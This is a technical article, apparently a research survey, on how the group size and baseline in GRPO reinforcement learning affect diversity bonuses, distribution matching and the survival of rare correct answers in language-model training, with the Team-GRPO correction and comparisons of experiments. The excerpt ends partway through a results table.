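With ordinary rewards, others(y) is a constant. With a diversity bonus, it is higher when y is unusual.

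To find the gradient of the group's expected total reward, multiply that total by ∇log π for each of the G responses and average. The total consists of a response's own reward and everyone else's, and all G responses contribute equally, so dividing by G gives

gradient of the group's average reward = average of [own(y) + others(y)] × ∇log π(y).

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other G − 1 responses, so its expected update is proportional to

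average of [own(y) − others(y)/(G − 1)] × ∇log π(y).

Mean-centring gives the same result multiplied by 1 − 1/G. In the group's average reward, a response's effect on the others has weight +1, but in GRPO it has weight −1/(G − 1). GRPO therefore penalises a response for raising the others' rewards and credits it for lowering them. The paper calls this a tournament because each response's payoff is its reward minus the average of the others', and these payoffs sum to zero.

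For example, suppose three of four responses give the same answer, with quality 1, and the fourth gives a different answer, with quality 0. Each response also earns a bonus equal to the share of the others that differ from it. The three identical responses earn 1.33 each and the odd one earns 1, for an average of 1.25. If the odd response had repeated the common answer, the average would have been 1. But the odd response's reward is below 1.25, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.25 and makes it less likely, even though it raised the group's average.

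### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Many diversity rewards have the form

reward = f(y) + λ × (average distance from y to the other responses),

where f is quality and λ sets the size of the bonus. Let D(y) be the average distance between y and a random response from the policy. Then own(y) is f(y) + λD(y).

Each of the other responses gets a fraction 1/(G − 1) of its bonus from its distance to y. There are G − 1 of them, so together they gain another λD(y), plus amounts that have nothing to do with y. The group's average reward therefore calls for f + 2λD. GRPO's update uses

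f + λD − λD/(G − 1) = f + λ × (G − 2)/(G − 1) × D.

The surviving share of the bonus is (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)).

| G | Weight on the others' rewards | Share of the bonus that survives | Increase in λ that would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | none |
| 4 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 3 times |
| 8 | −1/7 | 3/7 | 2.33 times |
| 16 | −1/15 | 7/15 | 2.14 times |
| 64 | −1/63 | 31/63 | 2.03 times |

The share approaches one half but never reaches it. A baseline from outside the group, such as the average reward on other prompts, preserves exactly half, because it leaves the effect on the other responses out of the update. On this measure, GRPO's baseline is worse at every group size than having no group baseline.

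Bonuses that compare three responses at a time keep less than a third of their weight. A score that every member of the group shares keeps none, because subtracting the mean removes it. Arabi and colleagues confirmed this in a ten-step pilot run, in which the gradient was zero at every step.

### Two good answers in a group of two

With G = 2, GRPO gives two equally good responses zero advantage whether they are different or the same. Suppose the reward is q × (1 + λd), where q = 0.8 is the quality of each response, d is the distance between them, and λ = 2. Each response gets a reward of 2.4 if the two differ completely (d = 1) and 0.8 if they are identical (d = 0). In both cases the two responses get equal rewards, so the update is zero, even though the rewards are three times as large when the responses differ.

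When the qualities differ, the first response's advantage is

½ × (q₁ − q₂) × (1 + λd).

Quality alone determines which of the two responses gets the positive advantage, and the distance between them only scales the advantages. With qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the advantages are ±0.1 if the responses make the same point and ±0.3 if they are completely different. A bonus meant to protect an unusual answer therefore triples its negative advantage when it is slightly worse, and increasing λ makes that advantage more negative. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, since at G = 2 it keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

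### When a larger bonus fixes the problem

The obvious remedy is to increase λ. This works exactly when G is at least 3 and the distance term is symmetric, meaning that each response in a pair gets the same bonus from the other. The last column of the table gives the required increase. If a developer changes the group size without also changing λ, the balance between quality and diversity will shift.

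DARLING's reward is asymmetric because it multiplies distance by the response's own quality, so the better of two responses gets a larger bonus from the same distance. We can split each pair's bonus into a part that both responses receive equally and a part that one gains and the other loses. The second part cancels out of the group's total. GRPO weights the equal part by (G − 2)/(G − 1) and the cancelling part by G/(G − 1). Changing λ scales both together, so in general no value of λ restores the intended objective. For G above 2, the cancelling part also means that the update is not the gradient of any function.

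How much this matters depends on the group size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* includes exact calculations for small sets of answers, with graded qualities and continuous distances. With the best λ, GRPO reached 11% of the achievable group reward at G = 2, 89% at G = 4 and 96% at G = 8. With the original λ, it reached 0.3%, 61% and 70%. In these examples, tuning λ therefore recovers nearly all of the achievable reward at G = 8, though it cannot fix the problem exactly.

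Larger groups do not always help. With a reward like Orney and colleagues', GRPO achieved 67% of the achievable value at G = 2 but 44% at G = 8, because training settled on a single correct strategy. When responses with the same correct answer shared one point, as in the diagnosis model, GRPO achieved 61% at G = 2 and 100% at G = 4 and G = 8.

### Team-GRPO

The correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. Let R be the total reward of a set of responses, calculated as if that set were the whole group. The advantage of response i is

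Aᵢ = R(all G responses) − G/(G − 1) × R(all except response i).

The first term includes response i's effect on the others with weight +1. The second term doesn't depend on response i, so it is a valid baseline. The expected update therefore points along the gradient of the group's average reward for every group size G.

In the earlier example with four responses, the total reward is 5. Without the odd response, the other three would earn 1 each. The odd response's advantage is therefore 5 − (4/3 × 3) = +1, compared with −0.25 under GRPO.

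For rewards based on pairwise distances, the correction requires only some extra arithmetic because the program has already calculated the distances. If a judge model scores the whole set at once, Team-GRPO needs G extra judgements per group. With two samples, removing one leaves a single response and therefore no pairwise distance. The method then subtracts an estimate based on the remaining response and on other prompts in the batch.

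Team-GRPO's updates are noisier than RLOO's. At a randomly chosen policy, with step sizes matched, their variance was 1.69 times that of RLOO at G = 4, 2.11 times at G = 8 and 1.07 times at G = 16. At G = 3 the ratio was 5.33, because removing a response leaves only one pair to compare. RLOO is less noisy partly because it cancels some of the signal. Its expected update differed from the true gradient by 39% to 86% of the gradient's length. Averaging over more prompts reduces variance but leaves this error unchanged.

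### A model whose policy can be read exactly

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tests the theory on Qwen3.5-9B. In the simplest experiment, the model chose one of four options by replying with a single letter. The probabilities of the four letters made up the whole policy, so it could be measured without sampling. Each response earned the quality of its chosen option (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus (λ = 1) equal to the share of the other responses in its group that chose differently.

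With this reward, mean-centred GRPO should maximise expected quality plus the surviving share of λ multiplied by the chance that two samples differ. The trained policies were close to the ones this formula predicts, which are shown below.

| Method | Predicted probabilities of the four options | Trained probability of the best option |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 2 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0, 0 | 87.8% |
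| GRPO, G = 8 | 79.2%, 20.8%, 0, 0 | 79.7% |
| Baseline from outside the group | 75%, 25%, 0, 0 | 75.0% to 75.8% |
| Team-GRPO, any G | 53.7%, 28.7%, 13.8%, 3.7% | 53.2% to 54.1% |

Raising λ to 5 made no difference to GRPO at G = 2. Tripling λ at G = 4 brought GRPO to almost the same policy as Team-GRPO, as the formula implies. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the results irregularly across group sizes. With this division, the best option's calculated final probability was 69% at G = 4, 81% at G = 6 and 71% at G = 8.

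### Matching human opinion

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. In the experiment, the model answered as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other samples that gave it. On average, this reward equals a constant minus the squared error, which is the sum over answers of the squared difference between the model's probability and the human share. The group's average reward is therefore highest, in expectation, when the model matches the human distribution.

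With two samples per prompt, the penalty for repetition applies to both responses or to neither, so it always cancels. The two responses' relative rewards then depend only on how popular their answers are, so the model should end up always giving the most popular answer.

Larger groups bring back part of the penalty, but not enough. If people split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% on a question, GRPO should converge to 72.5% and 27.5% for the top two answers at G = 4, and to 67.5% and 32.5% at G = 8. The other two answers disappear at both group sizes.

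The next table gives the squared error on 510 questions that were not in the training data. Before training, the error was 0.197.

| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean-centred | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO, with standard deviation | 0.508 | 0.207 | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

After two-sample GRPO, at least 90% of the model's samples agreed on 97% of the test items. Training the model to reflect human opinion had made it far less representative than before. Groups of four and eight avoided the most severe collapse but barely improved on the untrained model. Using a baseline from outside the group gave 0.131, between the results for GRPO and Team-GRPO at G = 2, as the theory predicts. Every method used the same reward and number of samples, so these differences are strong evidence that the baseline caused the failure.

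### Open-ended writing

The evidence from NoveltyBench is less clear, because no formula gives the best policy for free text. Training used the reward q × (1 + 2D), where D is a response's average distance from the others in its group. A language model converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distances were calculated between these lists. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of new answers, giving later ones less weight.

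| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with two-sample GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the model trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also found more variety and higher utility with Team-GRPO at both group sizes.

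Team-GRPO mostly preserved the diversity the model already had. GRPO gave better first answers, which is what matters in a product that shows each user one response. GRPO's result is a failure only if the responses are judged as a set, though the diversity bonus implies that the designer cares about the set.

Li and colleagues had better results with mean-centring at G = 8. On the same benchmark, DARLING produced 5.49 different answers, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after training for quality alone. Its bonus may be strong enough to work at reduced weight. DARLING gives a response no reward if every other response has the same meaning, whereas q × (1 + 2D) still rewards its quality. The two experiments also used different models and measures of distance, so comparing them can't establish why the results differed. *Creative Priming* (2026) still uses rewards of this type with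 standard GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation.

### Comparing a finite group with a target distribution

Another way to match a distribution is to compare the whole group with the target and give every member the resulting score. Arabi and colleagues studied this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A score shared by the whole group cancels when the group's average is subtracted, so they drew four groups of 64 responses for each prompt and compared each group's score with the average of the four.

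This trains the model to reduce the average distance between the target and a finite sample. Even a perfect model has an average distance above zero, because a finite sample often differs from the target. If the target is half heads, two flips of a fair coin miss it by 0.5 half the time, so the average distance is 0.25. With 64 flips it is still about 0.05.

Worse, an incorrect model can score better than a perfect one. Arabi and colleagues give an example with G = 64 in which one outcome has a probability of 90% and 64 rare outcomes share the other 10% equally. A model that always produces the common outcome has a distance of exactly 0.1, while a perfect model averages 0.1056. Each rare outcome should make up 0.16% of the sample, but a single appearance makes it 1.6%, ten times too much. Leaving out outcomes rarer than 1/G can therefore reduce the expected distance.

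In practice, this reward left the median error on the main training distributions at 0.55, where it had started. The bias may not be the only reason, because each batch contained at most four different advantage values, which made the training signal very coarse. The same reward did reduce the error by 25% to 31% on types of distribution that the model had not seen.

Their alternative gives each response its own reward:

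2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other responses with that outcome).

They call this the *witness advantage*. Before mean-centring, its expected update is exactly in the direction that reduces squared error, whatever the group size G. Mean-centring adds a term with weight 1/G that pushes the policy towards fewer outcomes. At G = 2, this term again makes the most common outcome take over. At G = 64, it moves the best policy at most 0.016 from the target in total variation.

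The tournament identity explains why. The witness advantage doubles the penalty for repetition relative to the reward in the GlobalOpinionQA experiment. The exact correction would multiply that penalty by 3 at G = 4 and by 2.03 at G = 64, so doubling is nearly right in large groups. On GlobalOpinionQA, the mean-centred witness advantage left an error of 0.096 at G = 4, compared with 0.074 for Team-GRPO. The two methods were about equal at G = 8.

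With groups of 64, the witness advantage reduced the median error on the same training distributions to 0.13. Arabi and colleagues also tried keeping only the sign of the reward, which shows whether an outcome was too rare or too frequent, but not by how much. This worked about as well except on distributions with many rare outcomes. If an outcome's target probability is below 1/63, the sign shows only whether the outcome appeared among the other 63 responses. Training would then raise the probability of an outcome with a 0.1% target to about 1.1%.

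### Which objective does the designer intend?

Team-GRPO is correct if the designer wants to maximise the group's total reward. A designer might instead want each response to earn credit for its own reward, with the other responses held fixed, which means putting zero weight on the others' rewards. GRPO's weight on them is −1/63 at G = 64 and approaches zero as the group grows, so a large group is nearly right for this aim, but no group is large enough to maximise the group total. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* argues that neither designer would want a negative weight, and gives an unbiased estimator for the zero-weight objective.

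The estimator has to suit the reward. The witness advantage is meant for a weight of zero, and using its formula as the reward in Team-GRPO would count the penalty for repetition twice. For the target of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the best policy would then be 35%, 27.5%, 20% and 17.5%, which is too even.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) defines an objective that does not depend on the group. It is a function of the model's distribution over answers, such as its entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The group is used only to estimate that distribution, so a larger group gives a better estimate of the same objective, which is close to the usual view of group size.

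A small group can still distort the estimate. Kulkarni and colleagues compared several measures of distance from a target mix. One, KL(target, policy), gives each response a reward equal to the target share of its category divided by the category's share of the group, minus one. Before mean-centring, this multiplies the intended correction for a category with probability p by 1 − (1 − p)^G, the same factor that limits MaxRL. A category the model produces 1% of the time gets 15% of its correction at G = 16 and 47% at G = 64. If a category is missing from the group, no response can earn a reward for it. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a wanted category fell below 2% of responses.

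If each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins within its group, the group's total reward is constant, so the model learns nothing from maximising it. The designer's aim must instead be for each response to win its comparisons. GRPO then multiplies the signal by G/(G − 1), which is harmless unless the reward includes other terms.

A group total can also reward different things as the group grows. Suppose a valid answer earns a point only if no other response in the group gives it. A response that gives an answer with a probability of 20% is the only one to do so 80% of the time at G = 2, but only 21% of the time at G = 8. Team-GRPO would follow the gradient correctly at both sizes, but it would be optimising a different objective at each.

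Orney and colleagues avoid this by fixing the size of the set they want to score, n, and drawing more than n samples. They score subsets of n responses and credit each response with the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average over all subsets. A developer who plans to show users four different suggestions could score sets of four while drawing eight or sixteen samples. The extra samples would reduce noise without changing the objective, which would still be the quality of a set of four. Because the method needs more samples than the set contains, it cannot score pairs from a group of two.

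## Does group size affect which correct answers survive training?

A reward that only checks correctness does nothing to preserve more than one way of solving a problem. In practice, training with such a reward often shifts probability from rare methods to common ones.

In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss of correct answers is worst for middle-sized groups, and their language-model results fit that pattern. However, the objective treats all correct answers equally at every group size, so the effect must come from how training proceeds.

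### How often an update misses a rare answer

Suppose a model solves a problem with pass rate p, and a rare set of correct responses, such as those using an unusual method, has probability t. A group of G responses contains none of the rare ones with probability (1 − t)^G. Some of these groups are silent, because the responses are all correct by common methods, with probability (p − t)^G, or all wrong, with probability (1 − p)^G. Subtracting both leaves the chance that a group produces an update but contains no rare correct response:

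(1 − t)^G − (p − t)^G − (1 − p)^G.

Plyusov and colleagues prove the same formula. The table applies it to a problem with a 50% pass rate.

| G | Updates but misses, t = 5% | Share of mixed groups that miss, t = 5% | Updates but misses, t = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 86% |
| 8 | 66% | 66% | 95% |
| 16 | 44% | 44% | 92% |
| 32 | 19% | 19% | 85% |

For t = 5%, the chance peaks at 72% with groups of five. For t = 0.5%, it peaks with groups of eight and is only slightly lower with groups of 32. Reducing it to 5% would take groups of about 600.

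In the third column, which covers only groups that produce an update, larger groups always miss the rare answers less often. Groups of two do well in the second column only because half of them produce no update. Intermediate group sizes are therefore worst for a fixed number of training steps, but not for a fixed number of useful updates.

### What happens to an answer that was not sampled

In a simple model, each answer has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so an update does not change the score of an unsampled answer. That answer's probability can still fall, because raising the scores of other answers reduces its share of the total.

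When a group misses a rare correct answer, the update can lower that answer's probability, but does not always do so. For example, suppose a common correct answer has probability 45%, a rare one has 5%, and fifty wrong answers have 1% each. A group of eight contains the common answer four times and four different wrong answers. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the pass rate from 50% to 51.2% but lowers the rare answer from 5% to 4.9%. If a single wrong answer instead held the whole 50% and appeared four times, lowering its probability would free enough for the rare answer to rise slightly.

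Plyusov and colleagues simulated a similar model with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers grew at every group size. Small groups and the largest group preserved most of the original correct answers, while middle-sized groups concentrated probability on a few of them. Only a group of 131,072 samples preserved almost all of the original correct answers throughout training.

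The simulation exaggerates the effect because its update follows the gradient of a sampled answer's probability, whereas GRPO follows the gradient of the log probability. The simulation therefore multiplies each update by the answer's current probability, which gives common answers an extra advantage. Its updates can also change the scores of unsampled answers directly.

### The average update can also favour common answers

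In the model with one score per answer, the average push on a correct answer's score is proportional to that answer's probability at every group size, so missing a rare answer in most groups does not bias the update against it. Small groups push a rare answer's score less often but by more each time.

Even this average update favours common correct answers over rare ones. If one correct answer is nine times as likely as another, its score rises nine times as fast, so the gap widens. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives this feedback, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training followed the average update indefinitely, the correct answer that was most common at the start would displace the other correct answers.

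On a single problem, group size affects only how fast the rarer correct answer loses probability. Changing G changes only the prompt weight, so if steps are small, the expected update takes the model through the same sequence of policies at every G. In the example with correct answers starting at 45% and 5%, the rarer answer has fallen to about 1.1% by the time the pass rate reaches 90% if the wrong answers are widely scattered, and to 3.5% if there is only one wrong answer. Both figures are the same at any group size.

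These figures depend on how the update rule turns the training signal into new probabilities. Rad and colleagues also analyse a rule that limits each step by its KL divergence from the current policy. Under that rule, the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor, so the rare answer would rise from 5% to 9% as the pass rate rose from 50% to 90%.

A real language model follows neither rule exactly, because all its answers share parameters. *Rewarding the Unlikely* provides some evidence that real training favours common answers. For 800 problems, it ranked the correct samples in each training group by their probability under the initial model and checked which had become more likely after GRPO. The samples ranked most likely had often increased in probability, but those ranked least likely almost never had. All these samples had appeared in training groups, so a failure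 to sample rare answers does not fully explain the result.

### What chance adds

When two correct answers are equally likely, the update favours neither on average, but one can appear more often in a group by chance. That answer gains probability, which makes it more likely to appear in the next group. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that, in a simple model with no penalty for moving away from the initial policy, REINFORCE and GRPO eventually settle on one of several equally good answers. Lochab and colleagues saw this in a small simulation, where GRPO started with equal probabilities for three correct answers and settled on an arbitrary one.

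Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a small population by luck. They estimate that the random part of an update shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the number of samples per prompt.

For original GRPO, we can calculate it exactly in the one-score model when two equally likely answers make up all the correct responses. A group with k correct responses gives each an advantage of √((G − k)/k). Averaging over k, the variance of the change in the gap between the two scores is

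[(1 − p) − (1 − p)^G]/G

per update, at a learning rate of 1. With a 50% pass rate, it falls from 0.125 at G = 2 to 0.062 at G = 8 and 0.016 at G = 32. With a 5% pass rate, it is 0.024, 0.036 and 0.024, so the middle size is the noisiest.

Each update also makes more progress when the group is larger. Dividing the variances for the 5% problem by the prompt weights at the same group sizes gives 0.024, 0.015 and 0.006, so for the same amount of progress, a larger group better preserves the balance between the two answers.

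Lochab and colleagues describe a rare answer as irreversibly lost once its probability falls well below 1/G. The average update towards the answer never reaches zero, so it could recover in principle, but a real run may be too short. Plyusov and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, so the model saw each problem at most ten times. An answer with a fixed probability of 0.1% would have an 8% chance of appearing at least once in those ten groups at G = 8, and a 27% chance at G = 32.

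### Testing five group sizes

Plyusov and colleagues tested the effect of group size on a language model by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems, with no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. They evaluated it on six mathematics benchmarks, as well as on instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions. The table gives average percentages.

| Method | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other pass@1 | Other pass@256 | Drift |
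|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 | – |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 18.7 | 59.7 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 17.7 | 55.7 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 | 0.46 |

For the last column, they sampled 800 responses to each of 256 training problems from the untrained model and kept the least likely 1% of the correct ones, 1,263 in all. Drift is the increase in the negative log-likelihood of these responses after training. It was lowest at G = 2, higher at G = 32 and highest at G = 8. Drift is only a proxy for the loss of solution methods, because a response can be unlikely due to odd wording as well as its reasoning.

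Pass@256 on mathematics follows the same pattern. It rose above the untrained model's score with groups of two and fell 6.4 points below it with groups of eight. Slower learning may partly explain the result for groups of two, but it cannot explain the result for groups of 32, which had higher mathematics pass@1 than groups of eight and still drifted less.

Pass@256 is only indirectly linked to lost methods. On a single problem, it depends only on the pass rate, so it cannot fall while the pass rate rises, even if methods disappear. If average pass@256 across a benchmark falls, the pass rate must have fallen on some of the problems. Losing a method could cause this if those problems need it, but there are other possible causes.

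The maze experiment confirms that pass@k can fall for reasons other than the loss of alternative correct answers. Each maze had only one accepted path, yet GRPO's pass@k often fell early in training before recovering. By the end of training, pass@256 was 67.3% at G = 4 and 76.9% at G = 128, with no marked dip at the group sizes in between.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a different explanation. A problem with a 2% pass rate has a pass@256 of 99.4%, so most problems that produce a correct answer in eight rollouts are already close to the maximum pass@256. Further updates on them can hardly raise pass@256 but can still narrow the policy.

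### Focal weighting

F-GRPO reduces the influence of problems the model already solves often. If k of the G responses are correct, it multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − k/G)^γ.

This is called *focal weighting*, after a similar technique in image recognition. The run in the table used γ = 0.5. With that setting, a group of eight gets a multiplier of 0.94 if one response is correct and 0.35 if seven are.

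At G = 8, F-GRPO matched GRPO at G = 32 on mathematics pass@256 (70.3% against 70.1%) with a quarter as many rollouts per problem. Its mathematics pass@1 was 0.6 points lower. On the other tasks, F-GRPO was better on both measures.

Plyusov and colleagues also tested the weighting at G = 8 on two other models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and with two GRPO variants, DAPO and CISPO, which limit update size differently. Across the nine combinations of model and algorithm, the weighting raised mathematics pass@256 by 0.3 to 8.1 points and never lowered pass@1. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, GPT-5.1 also rated the solution strategies as more varied on all four benchmarks it scored.

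Lochab and colleagues tested focal weighting independently and found a clearer drawback. Across three models, it raised average pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points over GRPO but lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Their own method, which directly gives rarer correct responses larger advantages, raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 ranged from 2.0 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

Focal weighting changes how much each problem counts in the objective. It does not favour rare answers within a problem, because all correct responses in a group still get the same advantage. If we calculate the prompt weight as before, with G = 8 and γ = 0.5, a problem with a 5% pass rate counts 1.76 times as much as one with a 50% pass rate, compared with 1.33 times under GRPO. A problem with a 95% pass rate counts 0.74 times as much, compared with 1.33 under GRPO. The model therefore changes less on problems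 where it has little left to gain but can still lose alternative methods. MaxRL also shifts weight away from easy problems, and it too improved pass@k.

### A change of objective or an effect of finite training?

On a single problem, group size changes only the speed and noise of training. Across problems, it also changes how much weight the original GRPO gives each prompt, which changes the objective. The experiment with five group sizes changed speed, noise and prompt weights together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

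Plyusov and colleagues ran a control that kept G = 8 and ordinary GRPO but cut the learning rate by 32%. This matched the average reduction in update size under focal weighting without changing the objective. Mathematics pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, closing 5.1 of the 6 points between groups of 8 and 32, and pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.8%. On the other tasks, the lower learning rate closed only 2 of 5.8 points.

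Most of the damage at G = 8 on mathematics therefore seems to depend on how training proceeded. The remaining gap, and the larger one on other tasks, could come from the prompt weights, less complete sampling of rare answers, or differences between runs. The published significance tests resample the models' test answers but do not repeat the training, so they do not measure differences between runs.

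A penalty for leaving the reference policy also helps correct answers survive. Dang and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty in REINFORCE, the final policy keeps correct answers in their original proportions. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for stationary policies implies the same for GRPO, because all correct answers to a problem have the same expected advantage. When Plyusov and colleagues added a small penalty with groups of 8, mathematics pass@256 rose to 72.0%, higher than GRPO achieved with groups of 32, while pass@1 was almost unchanged at 37.2%.

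## What happened in experiments that varied the group size?

No experiment can change the group size and nothing else. An update uses B prompts with G responses each, so raising G from 2 to 16 either multiplies the number of responses by eight or divides the number of prompts by eight. Runs with different group sizes can be matched on updates, passes through the data, total responses or hours of computing, but not on all of these at once. A larger group is also less likely to have the same reward for every response, which would give no learning signal, and under original GRPO it has a larger expected update.

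In published experiments, two samples per prompt did almost as well as 16, 512 did slightly better than 16, and sizes in between were hard to tell apart. These results are compatible because the experiments held different things constant.

### What each experiment held constant

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of 2 and 16 on mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues tested six group sizes with a fixed number of responses per update. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, compared groups of 16 and 512. The table also includes the mathematics runs of Plyusov and colleagues and the maze experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, both described earlier.

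| Experiment | Group sizes | Held constant | Changed along with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main runs | 2, 16 | 512 responses per update, ten passes through the data | At G = 16, eight times as many updates and total responses, and an eighth of the learning rate |
| Wu and colleagues, second set | 2 to 16 | 32 prompts per update, ten passes, learning rate | Total responses rise eightfold |
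| Zhou and colleagues, first test | 4 to 128 | 1,024 responses per update, number of updates | Prompts per update fall from 256 to 8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 16, 512 | Training time, roughly | At G = 512, eight times as many responses and a quarter as many prompts per step, and a higher learning rate |
| Plyusov and colleagues | 2 to 32 | Ten passes through the data | Responses per problem rise sixteenfold |
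| Tajwar and colleagues, mazes | 4 to 128 | 256 mazes per step, 9,000 steps, learning rate | Total responses rise 32-fold |

When the number of prompts is fixed, a better result at large G may simply come from more data. When the number of responses is fixed, it may come from using fewer prompts or repeating them less often.

### Silent groups under a fixed budget

Fixing the number of responses does not fix the amount of usable data. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, a method for training robot-control models, calculate how many responses it takes on average to get one group that is not silent:

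G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

They train with 512 responses per update. For tasks with a pass rate of 10%, their formula implies the following.

| G | Groups in 512 responses | Usable groups | Responses in usable groups | Responses per usable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 46 | 92 | 11 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 292 | 14 |
| 16 | 32 | 26 | 417 | 20 |
| 32 | 16 | 15 | 494 | 33 |

In a comparison at a fixed total of 512 responses, larger groups cover fewer prompts, which makes the data less varied, but more of the responses contribute to the update.

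Deng and colleagues kept G at eight and reduced the number of groups that gave no training signal by adding a small score for how well the robot carried out the task, such as how gently it treated nearby objects. The score had a weight of 0.2, so every success still earned more than every failure, but two failures could now earn different rewards. They subtracted the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward and did not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of failures, dividing would have cancelled the 0.2 weight and made small differences in handling count as much as success.

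On four simulated tasks, the method matched GRPO's best success rate with 22% to 56% fewer responses. The largest reduction was on a pot-lifting task, where GRPO had discarded 70% of its earliest batches because they gave no signal.

Breaking ties is not enough by itself, however. When Deng and colleagues replaced the quality score with a random number, training on the pot-lifting task never reached GRPO's collision-adjusted success rate. On another task, it reached GRPO's rate with 24% fewer responses, but only when the random score had a low weight. A lower share of silent groups is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a batch, which depends on whether the differences in reward carry useful information.

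### Two samples against sixteen

Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used two training sets of about 7,500 problems each, for five pairs of runs in total. They tested every model on five benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem.

The first version of the paper reports that two samples per prompt performed on par with 16, with an eighth of the responses and over 70% less training time. The revised version of January 2026 gives the result as 98.1% of the 16-sample performance, with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. The percentage depends on the measure, since averaging the published scores gives 97.4% for accuracy and 99.9% for pass@32.

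| Average over the five pairs of runs | Untrained | G = 2 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all benchmarks | 22.4% | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| Pass@32, all benchmarks | 51.6% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2025 | 7.9% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Pass@32, AIME 2025 | 27.6% | 36.2% | 38.5% |

A share of the final score overstates the benefit of both methods, because it includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement in accuracy that groups of 16 did, which is still a strong result for an eighth of the responses.

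The learning rate helps to explain this result. The runs with G = 2 made about 290 updates and those with G = 16 about 2,340, but the learning rate at G = 2 was eight times as high. Wu and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by its recent typical size, so the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the model. Both settings could therefore move the model about the same total distance. The result shows that the model didn't need 16 responses per problem to find a good direction, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of G.

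Wu and colleagues also argue that small groups do not hold the model back on hard problems. Eight groups of two contain as many responses as one group of 16, so if the pass rate does not fall during training, the eight groups are at least as likely to include a correct response. This argument assumes equal numbers of responses, but in their experiment each problem received 20 responses over ten passes at G = 2 and 160 at G = 16. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one correct response would be 18% with 20 responses and 80% with 160.

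The scores on AIME, the hardest benchmark in the table for these models, are consistent with some loss on hard problems. Groups of two kept 98.6% of the accuracy on MATH-500 but 94.3% on AIME. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point gap in pass@32 is less than one problem per run. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 9.6 points, or about three problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data gained 4.6.

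In a second set of runs, Wu and colleagues fixed the prompts per update and the learning rate and varied only G. The published table has identical scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on both training sets, which looks like a copying error. The averages below leave out the duplicate.

| G | Responses per run | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150,000 | 35.4% | 56.6% |
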